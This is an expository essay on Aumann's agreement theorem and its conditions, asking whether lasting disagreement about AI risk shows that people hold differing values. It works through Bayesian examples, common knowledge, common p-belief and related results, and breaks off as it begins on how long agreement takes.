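# How Bayesians with the same values can go on disagreeing after sharing their evidence

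## Inferring differing values from lasting disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of advanced AI spent several weeks in the spring of 2023 reading about the subject and arguing with each other. The pessimists, who gave a high probability to a catastrophe caused by AI, and the optimists, who gave it a low one, barely changed their views.

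Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long studied disagreements like this one. They usually begin with an idealised reasoner, a Bayesian, who gives every claim a probability and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. Under certain conditions, two Bayesians who pool what they know must end up with the same probability. Someone who knows this result only roughly, and sees well-informed people still disagreeing, may conclude that they disagree because they want different things. If that is true of pessimists and optimists about AI, further research may never bring them to agree, and they would do better to bargain or vote.

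Written out, the inference runs:

1. Rational people who share their evidence come to agree.
2. These people are rational and have shared their evidence.
3. They still disagree.
4. So their values differ.

Taken literally, this argument fails because its first two lines contradict the third. If rational people who share their evidence always agree, and these people are rational and have shared theirs, then they agree and there is no disagreement to explain. Anyone who concludes that their values differ has implicitly changed the first premise to "rational people who share their evidence *and their values* come to agree." With that change the argument is valid, since ignorance and irrationality are ruled out and only values remain. But the new premise is strong, because it implies that people can go on disagreeing only if they have different evidence, are irrational, or have different values.

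The claim about the particular people can also be false. In a few weeks of reading and talking, people share only part of what they have learned over their careers. "Disagree" is also ambiguous, since two people can differ over how probable a danger is or over what to do about it.

### Who reasons this way

Looser forms of the argument appear in writing about science and policy. Kaebnick's *Civic Learning When the Facts Are Politicized* comes closest to the four lines. He tentatively infers a difference in values from the persistence of mistakes about vaccination, writing that "the very difficulty of correcting these mistakes" suggests that the trouble lies more in people's "value commitments" than in a shortage of accurate facts.

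On climate change, Kaebnick relies instead on the fact that a person's party helps predict what they believe about warming. This correlation fits the idea that values drive the belief, but it fits equally well with members of the two parties trusting different sources. People who trust different sources will draw different conclusions whatever outcomes they want, and Kaebnick himself goes on to describe how much people take on faith and how upbringing and friends affect whom they trust.

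Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, makes the bolder claim that even where research first revealed an environmental problem, the controversy "exists only because conflict over values and interests also exists". He argues from disputes that more research failed to settle. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, scientists estimated for over a decade that water seeped through the rock at between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year. Samples from a new tunnel then suggested much faster flow, and a pooled estimate from seven outside experts ranged from 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Sarewitz blames an "excess of objectivity", meaning that there are so many facts about nature that each side can assemble its own scientifically respectable set.

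That explanation weakens the inference from lasting disagreement to differing values, because if the facts allow several legitimate assemblies, people with identical values could assemble them differently. Sarewitz partly allows for this when he suggests, "without saying anything about direction of causation", that a scientist's discipline goes along with the scientist's values. A molecular geneticist may well view genetically modified crops more favorably than an ecologist does. Part of the reason could be that they have spent twenty years learning different things, and so have different knowledge and models of the world.

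Others make a claim about policy, which is easier to defend. Adler reports the policy scholar Roger Pielke's view that differences over policy usually come from disagreements about fundamental values and seldom from missing information. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly treats many scientific disputes as stand-ins for arguments about capitalism, risk or the role of experts. Even if both are right about what people are fighting over, it does not follow that values explain why two people give different probabilities to the same event.

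"People with different values draw different inferences from the same evidence," writes the legal scholar Dan Kahan in *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012). This resembles the conclusion of the four lines, but Kahan's research measured people's values instead of inferring them from a failure to agree. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, and measured separately how they thought society should work. Respondents who favoured hierarchy and individualism gave an average rating of 3.15, while egalitarian and communitarian respondents gave 7.4. The gap was wider among people who did well on tests of scientific knowledge and numeracy, which counts against plain ignorance as the explanation. Even with a separate measurement of values,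 the researchers call their account of the result a "provisional understanding" that still needs experiments.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues come close to the opening premise in a related draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. They write that nothing in the picture of citizens as rational weighers of risk predicts that people with different values will draw radically different inferences from the same information. That is a weaker claim than saying the picture rules this out. They are also puzzled that the disagreement lines up with people's values, not merely that it persists.

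In Kahan's account, people with different "values" need not want different things for the climate. He imagines a barber in rural South Carolina who would lose his customers if he asked them to sign a petition on climate change. The barber's opinion has no effect on the climate but a large effect on his livelihood, so it is in his interest to believe what his neighbours believe. Kahan adds that groups with different values routinely agree on the evidence about fluoride in water or radiation from mobile phones, so a difference in values is not enough to produce a factual dispute.

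Writers on AI have made similar arguments. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* begins, "Most AI debates aren't really about evidence," but goes on to make a much weaker claim, that the evidence underdetermines the answer and people fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition and "in some cases, tribal identity". Several of the five disagreements are not about values. For instance, whether more capable systems tend to absorb human norms from their training is a question about how machines work.

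Matthews, a journalist who covered the 2023 project for Vox, ruled out lack of information as the cause of the lasting disagreement, but did not infer that people's values differed. He reasoned that if information had been lacking, so much exposure to new material and opposing views would have moved people further. He attributed the remaining disagreement to differing assumptions about how the world works and about which side has to prove its case. He was a little hasty in ruling out lack of information, since people can exchange a great deal and still hold back, or fail to get across, the part that matters.

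In *Productive Disagreement among Motivated Reasoners*, Hicks challenges this inference directly by asking how anyone could tell that a critic rejects a hypothesis only because of his values. He considers the charge fair once the scientist has cleared up every ambiguity and produced overwhelming evidence, which he thinks is practically impossible in many real cases. While uncertainty remains, he thinks that accusing an opponent of "only" following his values is a bad way to handle a dispute. The evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is far from overwhelming in either direction, so by this standard an observer has little justification for concluding that one side is only following its values.

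### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's *prior* is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it after updating on that evidence. The arithmetic of updating is easiest in *odds*, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1:9.

The *likelihood* is the probability a person gives the evidence on the assumption that a hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihood under the hypothesis by the likelihood under its negation gives the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

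posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning* states that one revises a belief in proportion to how much more consistent the new evidence is with that belief than with the alternative.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or prior odds of 1:99. The system then fails a safety test. The engineer believes that a dangerous system has a 55% chance of failing this test and a safe one has a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 55/5 = 11. The posterior odds are 11:99, or 1:9, which is a probability of 10%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous and 55 of those fail, while 9,900 are safe and 495 of those fail. Dangerous systems therefore account for 55 of the 550 failures, or 10%.

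Suppose a colleague sees the same test result and agrees about the test's reliability, but starts from a prior of 0.1%. The colleague's odds go from 1:999 to 11:999, a posterior of about 1.1%. Both people have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet one still assigns a probability about nine times as high as the other's. If they had started from the same prior and used the same likelihood ratio, they would have reached the same posterior. Their preferences do not enter the calculation. Keeping the amended premise therefore requires arguing that at least one of the priors was irrational, or that the colleagues had earlier evidence they never shared.

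### A probability and a verdict

Much public argument is about verdicts, such as whether to call a system dangerous or let a company release it. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, notes that there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory a scientist builds on it. Someone who has to act cannot wait for the gap to close, and must decide how probable a claim has to be before acting on it.

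That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C(false alarm) be the cost of calling a safe system dangerous and C(missed danger) the cost of calling a dangerous system safe, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. If the probability of danger is *p*, calling the system dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and calling it safe has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed danger). Calling it dangerous is the cheaper course when

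*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed danger)]

Suppose Ruth and Karl both put the probability that the system is dangerous at 10%. Ruth thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for raising the alarm is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Karl thinks it is 4 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, Ruth expects 0.9 units from raising the alarm and 1.9 from keeping quiet, so she calls the system dangerous. Karl expects 0.9 units from raising the alarm and 0.4 from keeping quiet, so he calls it safe.

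Ruth and Karl agree on how likely the danger is, but their verdicts will differ until new evidence moves that probability below 5% or above 20%, which may never happen. An observer who said that they weigh errors differently would be right, but that difference may itself rest on a forecast. Karl, for example, may weigh false alarms heavily because he expects AI to speed up medical research. People can also give the same verdict while disagreeing about the facts. If two people both use Ruth's 5% threshold, and one puts the probability at 6% and the other at 60%, someone who hears only their verdicts will never notice how far apart their estimates are.

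Sarewitz describes a real dispute that may have been of this kind. Oceanographers planned to measure global warming by sending sound long distances through the sea, and biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm nor rule out the harm. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objection. Their verdicts alone don't show why they disagreed. Perhaps both groups gave harm the same probability and differed over how much a harmed whale matters. But Sarewitz thinks their scientific training also affected how large they judged the risk to be, in which case they differed over the probability too.

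### What "without differing values" means

The discussion below is about disagreement over the probability itself. Two people disagree in this way *without differing values* when they rank outcomes in the same order, agree on how bad each of the two kinds of error is, and do not let wishful thinking affect their beliefs.

If two Bayesians rank outcomes the same way, they agree, for example, that human extinction is worse than a ten-year delay in useful technology, and that the delay is worse than a minor accident. If they also weigh errors the same way, they agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so they use the same threshold for a verdict.

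The condition about wishes excludes motivated reasoning, which would otherwise let people's values influence their probabilities. Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the communications failure*, recalls a 1950s experiment in which students from two colleges watched the same film of a football game between their teams. Students from the offending team's college reported half as many illegal plays as the others did. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the political version of this effect enters Bayes' rule through the likelihood ratio, because people weigh evidence by their political leanings instead of its bearing on the truth. The condition must be separate from the other two because people who rank outcomes identically can still hope for different answers. For example, a researcher with shares in an AI company and one who made her name by warning about AI may dread extinction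 equally, but each would still find it convenient to be right.

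## Aumann's agreement theorem and what it assumes

The slogan that rational people cannot agree to disagree comes from a theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proves that if two people start from the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if neither person has revealed any evidence. *Common knowledge* means that both people know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

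Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once one had the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they were students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe Aumann's paper.

### States, evidence and posteriors

The model starts with a set of *states*. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and exactly one of them is true. Both people have the same prior, a probability distribution *p* over the states. An *event* is the set of states in which some claim holds.

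Each person's evidence takes the form of a *partition*, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap and that together cover every state. A person learns which cell contains the true state and learns nothing else. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees works like this: it gives the same reading for every temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, so those temperatures form one cell. If ω is the true state and P₁(ω) is person 1's cell around it, then person 1's posterior for an event A is

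q₁(ω) = p(A ∩ P₁(ω)) / p(P₁(ω))

This is the share of the cell's probability that falls inside A. Person 2's posterior, q₂(ω), is calculated from person 2's cell in the same way.

*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by the same two economists, gives a nine-state example, retold here as a leak in a pipe with nine sections. The leak is equally likely to be in any section. Alice's instrument shows her whether it is in sections 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's shows him whether it is in sections 1–4, 5–8 or 9. A road crosses the pipe at sections 3 and 4, and Alice and Bob want to know whether the leak is under the road. The leak is actually in section 1.

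Alice knows that the leak is in sections 1–3. One of those three is under the road, so her posterior is 1/3. Bob knows that it is in sections 1–4, two of which are under the road, so his posterior is 1/2. The same arithmetic gives the posterior each of them would have had if the leak had been somewhere else:

| Leak in section | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
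| Alice's posterior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's posterior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice and Bob have the same prior and both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree. Their disagreement is consistent with the theorem because their posteriors are not yet common knowledge.

### Common knowledge

Common knowledge requires more than it may seem to. Collins introduces it with an old puzzle in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. Three children sit in a circle, each wearing a red hat. They know that every hat is red or white, and each can see the other two hats but not her own. A teacher asks each in turn whether she knows the colour of her hat, and all three say no. The teacher then announces that at least one hat is red and asks again. The first two still say no, but the third says that hers is red.

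The teacher told the children only what they could already see. But once the announcement was public, the first child's "no" meant that she did not see two white hats. If the third child's hat had been white, the second child would have known that her own was red. The second child also said no, so the third child's hat had to be red. This reasoning could not start before the announcement, because the third child could imagine the second child imagining that the first saw only white hats.

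Alice and Bob have a similar problem. In the model, a person *knows* an event when it contains every state in that person's cell. Alice knows that Bob's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in each of sections 1 to 3. Bob knows that Alice's is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in each of sections 1 to 4. But Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior. For all he knows, the leak is in section 4, in which case Alice's instrument would have pointed to sections 4–6 and she could not have told whether his posterior was 1/2 or 0.

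Aumann found a test for common knowledge that avoids checking an endless chain of such statements. It uses the *meet* of Alice's and Bob's partitions, which is the finest partition whose cells are each a union of Alice's cells and also a union of Bob's. An event E is common knowledge at ω exactly when M(ω), the cell of the meet that contains ω, lies entirely inside E.

Collins pictures the states as a field, with red fences around the cells of one person, Red, and blue fences around those of the other, Blue. A walker can climb any fence except where a red and a blue fence run together. Starting from the true state, the walker can reach every state that Red thinks Blue thinks Red thinks ... might be the true one. The double fences mark the boundary of the meet's cell. If the walker can reach a state where E is false, then at some state along the way Red or Blue does not know E, so some statement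 of the form "one knows that the other knows that ... E" is false at the true state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 2.17* argues this by working backwards along the walk to the true state.

Alice's and Bob's overlapping cells link all nine sections of the pipe. Sections 1 and 3 share one of Alice's cells, 3 and 4 one of Bob's, 4 and 6 one of Alice's, 6 and 8 one of Bob's, and 8 and 9 one of Alice's. The meet therefore has one cell, the whole pipe, and only an event that holds in all nine sections is common knowledge. Alice's posterior is 1/3 in only six sections and Bob's is 1/2 in only four, so neither value is common knowledge.

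Common knowledge of only one of the two posteriors doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which one person's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so it is common knowledge. The other person's posterior is 1/3 in three of the states and 1 in the fourth. In the true state, each person knows the other's posterior, yet one is 1/2 and the other is 1/3.

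### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge at the true state that Alice's posterior for A is q₁ and Bob's is q₂. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

1. Because Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it equals q₁ at every state in M, including the states that are not true.
2. M is a union of Alice's cells, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which do not overlap. In each of them her posterior is q₁, so p(A ∩ Cⱼ) = q₁ × p(Cⱼ).
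3. Adding these equations over all her cells gives p(A ∩ M) = q₁ × p(M). The probability of A given M is therefore q₁.
4. M is also a union of Bob's cells, and his posterior is q₂ in each of them. By the same addition, the probability of A given M is q₂.
5. Alice and Bob use the same *p*, so the probability of A given M is a single number, and q₁ = q₂.

A school works the same way. If 40% of the pupils in every class are girls, then 40% of the pupils in the school are girls. If the head teacher regroups the same pupils into new classes that all have the same share of girls as one another, that share must also be 40%.

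### How announcements lead to agreement

Alice and Bob can reach common knowledge just by telling each other their posteriors. In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's procedure, after each announcement the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Both can do this because both can work out the table of posteriors above.

| Announcement | Sections it rules out | Sections left |
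| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1–3 |

The first two announcements publicly rule out some possibilities, as the teacher's did with the hats, even though Alice and Bob already knew each other's posteriors. Bob then learns something when Alice repeats 1/3. If the leak were in section 4, her instrument would have pointed to sections 4–6, Bob's announcement would have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would now be certain that the leak was under the road. She isn't certain, so Bob rules out section 4 and his posterior falls to 1/3.

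Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that a conversation like this always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Each informative announcement rules out at least one state, so eventually neither person's announcement can rule out any more. Each person's posterior is then the same in every state still publicly possible. This makes the posteriors common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

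The probability they settle on may be inaccurate. Bonanno and Nehring (1997) give an example in their survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, which has the same title as Aumann's paper. Two scientists initially give a proposition a probability of 75%. They perform different experiments, which move one to 86% and the other to 71%, and then exchange opinions by email. The first moves to 78% and stays there, while the second goes up to 88% and then down to 78%. The proposition is false, so two experiments and a perfectly rational discussion have left both scientists slightly further from the truth.

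Two Bayesians who are on their way to agreeing can also look stubborn. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite list of alternating opinions could come from two such people with a common prior. The only restriction is that if one claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the first speaker says 3/4 three times, and the second replies 1/4 twice before switching to 3/4. Without that last reply, the transcript would show only two people repeating themselves. The economists construct the states to fit the list, so they have not shown that real stubborn disputes arise this way. But a transcript of opinions is not enough to establish that either speaker is irrational, even if it shows AI pessimists and optimists repeating their numbers for weeks.

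### The conditions

The theorem has four conditions:

1. **Common prior.** Both people start from one probability distribution over all the states.
2. **Bayesian updating.** Each person's posterior is that distribution conditioned on the cell he or she has learned.
3. **Partitional information.** Each person's possible evidence divides the states into cells that do not overlap, and the true state is always in the cell the person learns.
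4. **Common knowledge of the posteriors.** The meet's cell lies inside the event that the posteriors are q₁ and q₂.

Philosophers and economists argue most about whether rational people must have a common prior. In practice, people can also lack common knowledge, even after long discussion. The requirement that information be partitional gets less attention, although it includes several assumptions about knowledge.

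Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, lists these assumptions about knowledge: whatever a person knows is true, if she knows something then she knows that she knows it, and if she does not know something then she knows that she does not. Koessler considers the last the most demanding, because it means that she has thought of every possibility. He thinks such assumptions are reasonable only in a "small world", where people can take account of every possible surprise in advance. A card game is a small world, but forecasting the effects of a technology that nobody has built yet is much less like one.

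Partitions are a convenient way to set up the model, but they are a somewhat stronger assumption than the theorem requires. According to Bonanno and Nehring, the game theorist Dov Samet showed in 1990 that people still cannot agree to disagree if they are sometimes unaware of their own ignorance, provided that the other two assumptions hold.

Collins objects to the assumption that evidence is always true. Suppose a pipe has three sections, each equally likely to contain the leak. Alice has no instrument. Bob has a faulty one that always convinces him that the leak is not in section 3, even when it is. Alice gives section 3 a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 0. They started from the same prior, and both are fully aware of both numbers. Collins shows that the theorem still holds if people must give zero prior probability to any situation in which they would become certain of something false.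 He sees no good reason why people who know they are fallible should do that, and he concludes that the theorem is "perfectly correct" but "vacuous".

That seems too harsh. Bob gets into trouble because he conditions on "the leak is not in section 3" when he has only observed an instrument reading that indicates this. If he conditioned on the reading, and his prior allowed for faulty instruments, the theorem would apply to him again. Still, people constantly treat as settled things that later turn out to be false, and nobody can keep track of an error rate for every reading and recollection.

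In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman finds assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. Two people must have the same prior, update on it correctly and learn only truths. They must also have common knowledge that they do, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. He constructs six examples in which two people meet all the usual requirements and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but disagree because they lack some of this background knowledge.

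The background matters because the proof sums over every one of Alice's cells in M, including cells she is not in. If her prior were different in one of those cells, or if she would have updated incorrectly there, the sum would be wrong, even though she did everything correctly in the true state.

Aumann noticed one assumption of this kind, that each person knows the other's partition, and argued that it does not make the theorem less general. A full description of a state includes how information reaches each person, so if one person is unsure what the other can observe, the model only needs more states. Lederman's objection about the prior is harder to answer. The usual argument for a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence have the same beliefs. At most, this shows that two rational people share a prior, and it gives no reason to think they know that they do.

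### When all the evidence is shared

People often cite the theorem when they mean a simpler result. If two people with a common prior tell each other everything they have observed, they condition the same distribution on the same evidence, so they get the same value for *p*(A | evidence) and agree at once. This doesn't require common knowledge or rounds of announcements.

Rational people who share all their evidence come to agree if they have a common prior. Without one, they can still disagree, as with the engineer and the colleague who started from 1% and 0.1%. Aumann showed that people with a common prior must also agree when their evidence differs and remains private, once their opinions are common knowledge.

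The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reprinted by Econlib, explain this by calling another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Sometimes it is, but an opinion can also reveal nothing about what the person knows. In an example from *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two people each roll a fair die in private. Each gives a probability of 1/6 that the two numbers match, whatever their own die shows. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge from the start, so neither learns anything from exchanging them. If one of them says "I rolled a six", the other knows whether the numbers match.

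Cases like this are rare in a sense that the 1982 paper makes precise. If the dice are slightly unfair, so that each face has its own probability, a person's posterior reveals what he rolled. Exchanging opinions is then as good as exchanging evidence, at least for people who can do the inference.

People who already agree may also have to change their minds. The same post describes a coin that lands on its favoured side 90% of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both give a probability of 90% that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other infers that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and raises his own probability to about 94%. If they told each other exactly which flip they had seen, they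 would end at 90% if it was the same flip and at about 99% if it was not. The listener updates on what the speaker must have seen to hold her opinion, rather than averaging her opinion with his own.

### Likelihoods are part of the common prior

Two people with a common prior must agree not only on the initial probability of the hypothesis, but also on how probable each piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. This is because the prior *p* is a distribution over states, and the states describe the evidence as well as the hypothesis. The likelihood of evidence E under hypothesis H is p(E ∩ H) / p(H), and *p* fixes both of those numbers.

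Take the engineer again, who starts at 1% and expects 55% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones to fail the safety test. A tester also starts at 1% and agrees about dangerous systems, but thinks the test is fussier, so that a safe system fails it 20% of the time. There are four states, and the two people distribute their probability over them as follows:

| State | Engineer | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
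| Dangerous, fails the test | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Dangerous, passes | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Safe, fails the test | 4.95% | 19.8% |
| Safe, passes | 94.05% | 79.2% |

The theorem does not apply to the engineer and the tester because their columns are different distributions. The dangerous states add up to 1% in both columns, so we would ordinarily say that the two have the same prior for danger. But if the system fails, the engineer's posterior is 10%, as before, while the tester's is 0.55/20.35, or about 2.7%. Both have seen the same result and hidden nothing, and however often they tell each other these numbers, neither has a reason to change their own.

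Aumann uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate how much the common prior has to cover. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin in private. Under that prior, someone who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. If each person tosses once, and one gets heads and the other tails, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. If both know that each had one toss, they can infer each other's results from the posteriors, and both move to 1/2.

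Now suppose each has four tosses, with three heads for one person and one for the other. The posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but this time neither person knows how many tosses the other had. A posterior of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss, three in four or five in seven. Each may trust his own tosses more. To interpret the other's posterior, each needs probabilities for how many tosses the other had, and the theorem guarantees agreement only because Aumann assumes that they start with the same probabilities for that as well. If they started with different ones, they would assign different likelihoods to hearing "1/3", and agreement would not be guaranteed even if they had the same prior about the coin.

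For the same reason, people who are said to have the same prior but interpret the evidence differently never had a common prior, so they are not an exception to the theorem. This is easier to see if, like Cowen and Hanson, we describe the condition as two people believing the same thing when given the same information, rather than use the word "prior".

### Where values could enter

The theorem assumes nothing about what people want. Its model consists of states, probabilities, two partitions and an event, with no measure of how good or bad a state would be. Two people with identical aims may therefore disagree about how probable a catastrophe is if they don't meet the theorem's conditions, while any two people who do meet them must agree, even if their aims are opposed.

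Aumann's theorem does not by itself justify inferring from lasting disagreement that people have different values. That inference needs a premise about people who share their evidence and values, but the theorem is about people who share a prior, and people with the same values can have different priors. If two people's posteriors are common knowledge and still differ, then either another of the theorem's conditions has failed or the two lack the background knowledge Lederman describes.

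A person's wishes might be the reason a condition fails. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's judgement often disagree about probabilities, and suggested that each may think the other makes systematic errors. He also reported a suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Someone who does that is not updating by Bayes' rule, and their values would then explain the disagreement. But lasting disagreement alone would not show that a person had ignored something, so an observer would need other evidence of that.

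Values do matter directly once the question is what to do. Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach separately extended the theorem from probabilities to actions in the 1980s, as Bonanno and Nehring describe. In Bacharach's story, two detectives from the same police school work on a murder without exchanging clues. The night before each must decide whom to arrest, they tell each other their plans. Once the plans are common knowledge, the theorem implies that they will arrest the same person, even though neither knows what the other has found.

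This works because the school taught them the same rule for getting from evidence to an arrest. The rule also has to be consistent, in the sense that a detective who would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a certain stain turned out to be should arrest him without waiting for the laboratory. Ruth and Karl follow different rules, because they have different thresholds for raising the alarm. It can therefore be common knowledge between them that they give the danger the same probability and that only Ruth will raise the alarm.

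## When evidence and opinions are only partly shared

People with a common prior can tell each other their probabilities, agree, and still leave the decisive evidence unshared. Suppose a system has two programs and works only if both use the same units. Alice has read one program and Bob the other, and the four combinations are equally likely:

| State | Alice's program | Bob's program | Same units? |
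| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | metres | metres | yes |
| 2 | metres | feet | no |
| 3 | feet | metres | no |
| 4 | feet | feet | yes |

Suppose four states are equally likely. Alice can tell states {1, 2} from {3, 4}, Bob can tell {1, 3} from {2, 4}, and the units match in states {1, 4}. Whatever Alice has read, the units match in one of the two states she still considers possible, so her posterior that they match is 1/2, and so is Bob's. Both posteriors are the same in every state, so they are common knowledge before anyone speaks, and announcing them rules nothing out. But if Alice says "metres" and Bob says "feet", they both know that the system won't work.

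Suppose Carol and Dan start from the same prior and read the same two programs but, unlike Alice and Bob, tell each other the units. They give a match a probability of 0, while Alice and Bob still give it 1/2. Both pairs have the same combined evidence, so comparing only what they read would not explain the difference.

As with the fair dice, the example works only because the probabilities balance exactly.

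### Many rounds of "I know that you know"

Alice and Bob at least agree with each other. For two people with a common prior to disagree, something else has to be missing, most obviously common knowledge of their posteriors. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long chain of "I know that you know that I know" can be a poor substitute for common knowledge.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Rubinstein's Proof*), Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. There is a 51% chance that conditions are ordinary, in which case A is best for both. Otherwise conditions are unusual, and both gain if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than she could have gained. Only Lizzi learns which conditions hold. If they are unusual, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and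 so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Joanna has received nothing, either conditions are ordinary (51%) or the first message got lost (49% × ε). With ε at 1%, ordinary conditions are more than 99% likely, so she chooses A. If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or Joanna's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the original message arrived. Joanna has therefore probably received nothing and will choose A, so Lizzi should choose A too. The same reasoning applies to Joanna's unanswered confirmation and to every later message. Even after a hundred messages, when both players know that conditions are unusual and know that the other knows it, through dozens of levels, they still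 choose A.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result from two people communicating through a mail server to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Researchers in a field meet in roughly this way.

Lizzi and Joanna fail to coordinate, but they don't disagree about the conditions. A similar gap can keep people's probabilities different for any finite number of rounds of conversation, as in the examples Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct, where the speakers look stubborn.

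### Common p-belief

Counting levels of knowledge is therefore a bad measure of how close people are to common knowledge. According to *Relaxing Common Belief* (2021), an early version of Rubinstein's paper inspired Dov Monderer and Dov Samet to find a better one, which they published in 1989. Their measure replaces certainty with a probability of at least *p*.

A person *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. Two people's posteriors are *common p-belief* if an evident p-belief event has happened and, whenever it happens, both people p-believe that the posteriors have those values. A conversation across a table comes close to this, since each person can be nearly sure that both heard the numbers.

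Monderer and Samet proved that posteriors that are common *p*-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996) lowered the limit to 1 − *p* in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. If *p* is 95%, the limit falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches the new limit. We can adapt it to a pipe with a leak that is equally likely to be in any of eleven sections. Alice's instrument shows only whether the leak is in section 11, and Bob's shows only whether it is in section 1. The leak is in section 5, and both are asked whether it is in sections 1–10. Alice is certain that it is. Bob knows only that it is in sections 2–11, so he says 90%. They would have these same posteriors if the leak were anywhere in sections 2–10, and in each of those cases both would give at least 90% probability to the leak being in sections 2–10. The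 posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 10 points.

The limit follows from a change to Aumann's proof, in which both posteriors are averages over the same region of states. Here they are averages over two slightly different regions, and the overlap makes up at least *p* of each. The states outside the overlap can therefore move each average by at most 1 − *p*.

People often state a rough range instead of a number. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian show in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) that if it is common knowledge that one person's posterior lies in one range and the other's in another, the ranges must overlap. So if it is common knowledge that a pessimist is above 20% and an optimist below 2%, at least one of the theorem's other conditions has failed, even if neither has given an exact figure. Small errors change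 this result only slightly. Suppose each person can recognise the situation in which the ranges are supposed to hold, with errors amounting to at most 2% of its probability, and the ranges are wrong in at most another 2% of it. The ranges can then be at most about 6 percentage points apart.

However many messages arrive, Lizzi and Joanna each think it more likely than not that their own last one got lost, so the unusual conditions never become common p-belief for any *p* above 1/2. Two people who state their numbers face to face are in a much better position, so a large gap between their numbers needs another explanation.

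### How long agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Aaronson found that Bayesians need surprisingly few messages to agree. He was testing whether they go on disagreeing simply because they haven't talked for long enough, and had expected the answer to be yes.

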